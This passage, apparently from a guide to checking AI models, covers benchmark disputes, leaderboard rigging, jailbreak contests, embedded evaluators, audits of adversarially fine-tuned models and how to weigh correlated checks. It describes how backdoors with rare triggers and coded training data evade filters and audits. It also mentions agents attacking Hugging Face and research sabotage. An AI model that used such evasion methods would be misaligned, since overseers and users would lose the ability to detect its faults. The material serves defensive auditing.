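| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
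| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

The drop on HumanEval is about three answers out of 164 and could easily be chance, but the drop on GSM8K is about 50 out of 1,319, which is too many to explain by chance.

The tests showed that the weights people downloaded in September did not perform as claimed, and that the private service gave better results. By Chaudhary's own account, the evaluation code was also faulty. Nobody established what the private service was running, or that anyone intended to deceive.

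The evidence for the Claude allegation was indirect. A model can call itself Claude just because its training data includes text that Claude wrote. A missing word is harder to explain that way, and it would fit a filter meant to hide the model's name. Chaudhary denied using such a filter and said he could reproduce some of the odd behaviour. But one user pointed out that he had had a month to train a new model to behave like the old service. If HyperWrite had published hashes of the private service's weights in September, people could at least have checked whether the October files matched them.

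The corrected scores also came from the developers' side. Shumer, who had invested in Glaive, said he was still trying to reproduce them himself. But outsiders now had the data and code, and they soon found problems. One noticed that the phrase "as an AI language model" appeared many times in the training data, a sign that another chatbot had probably written part of it.

### Public leaderboards

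Reflection's scores led Nvidia researcher Jim Fan to warn that developers can easily manipulate benchmarks, for example by training a model on reworded test questions. The Decoder reported that he recommended private tests or Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

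1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points to about 53%.

Voting removes the fixed answer key, but developers can still choose which models to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several unreleased versions privately on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance gave each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above the true one. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said that they had openly allowed tests of unreleased models.

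A developer can also enter a model that its customers won't get. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, but the released version ranked far lower. The problem is much the same as with Reflection's private service, although Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version.

Dishonest voters can also distort the rankings. Hiding the models' names protects the vote only if voters can't recognise a model by its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, which would let an attacker vote for a favourite whenever it appeared. In an offline simulation of the site without defences against automated voting, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings.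 The researchers worked with the site's operators on defences that make such an attack more expensive.

Even an honest vote records only which answer a visitor preferred. Someone quickly comparing two pieces of code may pick the one with the better explanation and miss its security flaw. A model with a backdoor could rank first, because almost no visitor would type the trigger.

### Open testing contests

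An open testing contest pays people to make models fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The researchers collected some of the strongest attacks into a benchmark. Nearly all the agents they tested on it broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

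About one attempt in thirty succeeded in the contest. That rate doesn't predict how often the agents would fail in ordinary use, or even under attack, because contestants try hundreds of poor ideas and then reuse one that works. The contest is more useful for showing that skilled people could get past the agents' rules repeatedly, and that many of their attacks also worked on other models.

The result can depend on who does the testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes a programme in which Anthropic invited testers to attack filters meant to stop a model giving help with dangerous weapons. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on every forbidden question. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week. The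 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The two versions differed, and the first also refused many harmless requests, so this isn't a fair comparison of invited and public testers. But it does show that when one group of experts finds no flaws, there is little guarantee that the next group won't find any. An open contest is also biased, because people look for whatever wins prizes. Someone who finds a valuable attack may prefer to sell it or keep it secret rather than submit it.

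Large groups of testers are good at finding common failures. If an assistant misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand, and 500 people each have 20 conversations with it, there is a more than 99.99% chance that at least one of them will see the fault. Large groups are also good at exposing inflated claims about downloadable models, since anyone can repeat the test. Adding testers hardly helps to find a rare trigger, which even hundreds of thousands of random guesses would almost certainly miss. Outside testers also can't examine training records or a model that the company hasn't released.

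### Appointed evaluators

Companies have begun to let a few chosen evaluators see such material. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught faults such as the one behind the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but outsiders clearly can't test a model they don't know exists.

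On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings from a report but can't veto it.

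A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to wait. The rest of the terms differ from one assessor to another:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it can examine | Particular conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Needs clearance for substantive talks with employees who are not on an approved list |
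| METR | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

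Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, including any results that the public can't see.

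Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), does not allow OpenAI to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm it. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

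Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees helps evaluators discover what they have failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

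#### What redaction does to a report

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can limit what a report discloses even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

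Readers therefore at least know that evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it. The same limit applies to a disagreement METR reported that day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

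In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra points out that readers could then form their own view of the risk and tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. By that standard, METR's November assessment is much less useful to outsiders than one with the evidence left in.

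An appointed evaluator also can't satisfy the fourth step of the replication protocol on its own. If only one team sees the private records and no other team is allowed to repeat its work, a mistake in its analysis can go unnoticed. Having two teams examine the same training run would partly solve this, even if neither could publish the data.

#### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. It accepts no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR to the supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank can't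 send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, because even an evaluator with no friends at the company might soften a report to avoid losing access. But METR's published work is evidence that it will criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) called the evidence in one section of an Anthropic risk report inadequate. Among other faults, the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR still agreed with the section's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based this partly on other evidence, including its own tests.

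Anthropic's terms have also become less restrictive. For an earlier review, published on 20 October, the company could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. However, the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, not the wider evidence that METR's team can now see.

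Other evaluators are paid. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic says it would be better for the money to come from a shared fund or a government. A shared fund would make it harder for one company to punish an unwelcome finding by withholding payment, but the company would still control the evaluators' access.

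### Paying validators for their verdicts

Some proposals would replace the chosen evaluator with a market, in which people earn money for exposing errors and lose it for making them. In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) describe one such system, which they are developing at the company Operator Labs. A tester deposits a bond, runs the agreed tests and publishes the results with the supporting evidence. Anyone can then challenge the results for a limited time. A verifier decides the dispute, and a successful challenger receives the tester's bond. The verifier must also deposit a bond, because others can challenge the ruling.

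Let *B* be the tester's bond, *F* the cost of demonstrating an error and *P* the challenger's estimate of the probability that there is one. The challenger's expected gain is *P* × *B* − *F*, so a challenge is worthwhile if

*B* > *F* / *P*

If demonstrating an error costs $2,000 and the challenger sees a 10% chance that the result is wrong, the bond has to exceed $20,000. If the challenger must also risk a $1,000 deposit, the bond has to exceed $29,000. If the challenger sees only a 0.1% chance of an error, the bond has to exceed $2 million even without the deposit.

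Shi and Joo argue that a tester would then have no rational reason to cheat. The formula doesn't establish this, because it compares the bond with the cost of a challenge and leaves out what the tester could gain by cheating. A startup that expects a false score to bring in millions in investment could pay a dishonest tester many times the $20,000 bond.

The argument also assumes that if a result is wrong, at least one participant can detect and demonstrate the error at a finite cost. That's reasonable for a benchmark score with published prompts and weights, but not for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. Shi and Joo accept that the system should handle only claims that people can refute in practice, and that it needs verifiers who think differently from one another. Hiring more verifiers won't add that diversity if most of them ask similar AI models for the answer, since the models tend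 to make the same mistakes. The proposal includes no experiment.

A simpler scheme would pay validators for agreeing with the majority, much as Gaia's network would penalise hosts whose answers differ from the group's. Suppose nine validators each report whether a model is sound. Those in the majority earn $50, and those in the minority lose $1,000. One validator happens to find a trigger and knows that the model has a backdoor, but thinks there is only a 2% chance that most of the others will report a fault. On average, the validator's payoff is:

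- for reporting the backdoor, 0.02 × $50 − 0.98 × $1,000 = −$979
- for calling the model sound, 0.98 × $50 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $29

The validator therefore does better by reporting that a faulty model is sound, and the published verdict may be unanimous. Larger penalties only increase how much the validator loses by reporting honestly.

Paying for a demonstration that others can repeat is safer. Once the validator publishes the trigger, anyone can type it and see the backdoor work, whatever the majority had expected. If nobody claims the reward, the model may be sound, or the search may have cost more than the reward.

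## Weighing the results together

Someone who runs several checks on a model often gets conflicting results. The training data may look clean while one test conversation in a thousand looks bad, or independent testers may pass a model that an auditing agent rated as risky. To decide whether to trust the model, the checker also needs to know how often each check is wrong, how common faulty models are, whether the checks tend to miss the same faults, and how serious a mistake would be.

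### Combining tools in one audit

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measures how much each kind of evidence adds. It studies companies that let customers fine-tune a model by uploading data. A customer can misuse such a service to remove the model's safeguards, and the company wants to detect this before the customer can use the fine-tuned model.

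Egler and colleagues made eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI's models. The harmful ones included backdoors, requests and answers hidden in a code, a few bad examples among many ordinary ones, and data that passed on a bad trait with no visible sign of it. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. Egler and colleagues could use the benign fine-tunes to count false alarms, which Sheshadri and colleagues could not do with AuditBench.

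The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the experiment, it could read the fine-tuning data, question the model from before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set. The table gives the detection rate when the alarm threshold is set to allow a false positive rate of 0%, 1% or 5%.

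| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark the agent can adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus running code (the full set) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

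The data was useful mainly because the agent could learn from it what to ask. Many of the harmful models looked fairly safe when the agent made harmful requests in plain words. They misbehaved only when the request had a particular form, such as a trigger or a code. The agent was unlikely to guess that form, but it could learn it from a few training examples, put its own requests in the same form, and compare the two models' answers. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models were also easier to detect from their data than by questioning them.

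Adding a tool sometimes lowered the detection rate. At a 1% false positive rate, it was 23.1% with data alone but 20.3% with data and questions. A better-equipped agent also finds more wrong with benign models, since ordinary fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safeguards and a persistent agent can get a bad answer out of a sound model. If benign models get high scores, the company has to raise its alarm threshold, and it then misses harmful models with the same scores.

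Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were of little use. A company has to decide whether this behavior counts as a fault before it can measure a false positive rate.

The figures for the full set of tools depend on a single benign audit. At a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits (56.2%) and one of the 100 benign ones. Avoiding that false alarm requires a threshold of 10, which only 10 of the harmful audits (6.2%) reached. The 4.2% in the row above probably also reflects one or two high scores for benign models, because the two sets of tools did almost equally well at a 5% false positive rate.

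If the 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5.4%. But they covered only five benign models, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would treat other models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this, though it tests a different method for finding poisoned models. Its method flagged one of 30 clean models, and when the researchers repeated the test with newly generated answers, it flagged the same one each time.

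Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of a model and gave the reports to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further. Using only data and questions, this arrangement detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with these tools costs about $1, while the average fine-tune in the experiment cost $120, so a company could afford to do this routinely.

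### What a flag means

A company needs to know the chance that a flagged model is harmful, which depends on how common harmful models are as well as on the audit's error rates. Suppose it audits 10,000 models, of which 100 are harmful, with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful models | 56 | 44 |
| 9,900 sound models | 99 | 9,801 |

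About 36% of the flagged models (56 of 155) are harmful, compared with about 0.4% of the cleared models (44 of 9,845). If only one model in 10,000 were harmful, a million audits would flag 56 harmful models and 9,999 sound ones, so about 0.6% of flagged models would be harmful.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a model is harmful by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 56 here. A clean result multiplies them by the share of harmful models missed divided by the share of sound models cleared. That is 0.438 / 0.99, or about 0.44, so passing this audit cuts the odds by only a little more than half.

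*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violence, works out how selective a check has to be. If 1% of cases are bad, a flag is right at least half the time only if the detection rate is at least 99 times the false positive rate. With a detection rate of 56.2%, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.57%, and 100 audits of benign models are far too few to tell 0.57% from 1%. If the false positive rate were actually 5%, only about 10% of flagged models would be harmful.

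Two checks with the same detection rate can differ greatly in value. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases, about the same share as the full set of tools caught. But they also flagged 17 of 49 sound cases. At those rates, if 1% of cases were sabotaged, only 1.6% of flagged cases would be sabotaged.

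Nobody knows what share of real models is harmful, so a checker can repeat the calculation with several plausible figures and see whether the decision changes. The checker can reasonably assume a higher figure for a model from an anonymous account than for one the company's own staff fine-tuned.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose two checks each miss half of all faulty models. If their misses are unrelated, the second check catches half of what the first one missed, and together they miss a quarter. If they miss the same models, the second check adds nothing and together they still miss half.

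The difference between independent and shared failures grows with the number of checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always coincide. Real checks usually fall in between. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and that both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. When a judge was paired with a set of fixed rules, their failures were close to independent.

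Using different kinds of checks helps, but diversity doesn't guarantee independence, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out in discussing the Large Hadron Collider's safety systems. A data audit and a behaviour test, for example, can both miss a trait that came from harmless-looking data. If the same language model grades the data and the answers, its blind spots affect both results, and even different models often make the same mistakes. The best way to find out whether two checks are independent is to run both on the same planted faults and count how many both miss.

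The checker also needs a rule for combining the results. The table shows what happens with two independent checks that each have a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, if 1% of models are faulty:

| Rule | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one check | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| Flag if either check does | 75% | 2% | 28% |
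| Flag only if both do | 25% | 0.01% | 96% |

Flagging a model that fails any one check is a sensible way to choose which models to investigate, but each added check raises the chance of a false alarm. With 100 independent tests that each have a false positive rate of 1%, a sound model has a 63% chance of failing at least one. In *Localize-and-Detect*, testing every task that an attacker might have poisoned flagged most of the clean models, so the method first shortlists suspicious tasks.

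### A procedure for deciding

1. Write down what the model will do, which faults would matter and what each kind of mistake would cost. Set the alarm thresholds before seeing any results, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards.
2. Confirm which model it is. If that fails, find out why before testing anything else.
3. Run all the checks that the available access allows.
4. Investigate every flag with a different kind of check.
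5. Estimate the chance that the model is faulty, and compare it with the highest chance that the stakes allow.
6. Accept the model, reject it or accept it with limits. Record the version, the date and the changes that would make the decision out of date.

The third step depends on what the checker can reach:

| Access | Checks to run | Faults they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| A remote service | Comparison with a genuine copy or saved answers; behaviour tests; an auditing agent | Backdoors with rare triggers; later changes by the host |
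| Downloaded weights | Hashes and signatures; behaviour tests; a search for triggers; diffing, if the original model is available | Faults that the original model shares; backdoors with varied responses |
| Weights and fine-tuning data | All of these, plus grading every example and using the data to choose test questions | Traits from harmless-looking data |
| Weights, data and training records | All of these, plus re-running parts of the training | Undeclared data in a few updates; traits from harmless-looking data |

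Evaluators may not even be able to test a model's behaviour properly through a remote service. Charnock and colleagues note that the company's safeguards can hide the model's abilities, and that request limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

#### How the stakes set the threshold

Let *H* be the loss from using a faulty model and *C* the loss from rejecting a sound one. If *p* is the chance that the model is faulty, rejecting it is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

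*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If replacing a model would cost a firm $20,000 and using a faulty one would cost $1 million, the highest acceptable chance of a fault is about 2%. Suppose one model in a hundred is faulty. A model that passes the full audit then has a 0.4% chance of being faulty, which is low enough to accept. A flagged model has a 36% chance, so the firm would do better to replace it.

If a faulty model would cost $10 million, the limit falls to 0.2%. Even a model that passes this audit would then be too risky to use, so the firm needs better evidence or a way to reduce the possible damage.

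Better evidence can be expensive. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that their lowest level of assurance, an audit of a few weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at this level largely take the company's word and can't detect deliberate concealment. The next level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. It can reveal gaps between a company's policies and its practices in the areas examined, but not sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues suggest the lower levels where an audit error would do less harm, and the higher ones where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

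#### After a flag

The checker should first save the prompts, answers, settings and exact model version, and restrict the model if people are already using it. The checker should then look for a harmless explanation. In *Localize-and-Detect*, three of the four false positives came from one model whose fine-tuning had taught it to use the word "record" in almost every answer to a legitimate task. Someone could have discovered this by reading the training data.

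A suspicious request should also be given to the original model, or the data searched for whatever seemed to trigger the behaviour. Repeating the same audit is not enough because it may produce the same error. If a request reliably produces the harmful behaviour in the new model but not in the original, the overall share of harmful models hardly affects the conclusion any more.

The flag is still evidence that the model is harmful, even if the investigation finds nothing. Suppose a flagged model with a 36% chance of being harmful passes a second, independent check with the same error rates. Its chance of being harmful falls only to about 20%, which is still ten times the limit in the $1 million example.

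#### When to repeat the checks

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update to an AI system reopens only the parts of the evaluation that it affects, and the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes and on how hard it is to see what changed. If a company replaces a filter, for example, it has to repeat the behaviour tests of the whole system, but its audit of the model's training data is still valid. If it fine-tunes the model again, it has to audit the new data and repeat the behaviour tests. A new task or new tools also require new tests, even if the weights stay the same.

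Customers of remote services may not know that anything has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model being served was the one in its safety report. The model name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine companies offered dated or numbered versions. Customers should request one of these where possible, although the filters and standing instructions around it may still change.

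Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount, or when a dangerous ability appears. For smaller shifts in behaviour, the company would have to update its documentation. If it changed a component such as a filter, it would have to log and disclose the change. Their thresholds are only illustrative. A company might also learn to do well on the standard test questions while its model changed in other ways.

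Customers can check for changes themselves by saving a set of requests and sending them to each new version. *RADE* (2026) suggests recording whether the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person or authorises an action, then calculating the share of requests whose outcome changed. If 30 of 2,000 outcomes changed, the share is 1.5%, and someone should read those 30. The measure can't detect a change from a correct drug dose to a wrong one, because the system answered both times, so customers also have to score the answers for accuracy. They should also add new requests to the saved set.

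#### When to limit what the model can do

Sometimes there will not be enough evidence to trust the model. The developer may refuse access to the data, nobody may have measured how well the checks detect the kind of fault that matters, or the possible loss may be so large that no available test could justify the risk. A company can still use the model in these cases if it limits the damage a fault could do.

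The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. It says organisations should give each agent the fewest permissions it needs, extend its access in stages, and cut that access automatically if it behaves unexpectedly. People should approve actions that are hard to reverse, and the agent should not decide when approval is necessary. The agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until testing methods mature, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

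For example, a shop could let an agent draft refunds but require an employee to approve any above $50. It could also cap total daily refunds and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them. If these measures reduced the worst plausible loss from $10 million to $1 million, the acceptable chance of a fault in the earlier example would rise from 0.2% to 2%, and the model that passed the audit would qualify.

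Limiting a model's permissions doesn't help much when the harm comes from the text it writes. A model with no access to other systems can still recommend the wrong product or write code with a security hole, so someone has to check the advice or the code before anyone relies on it.
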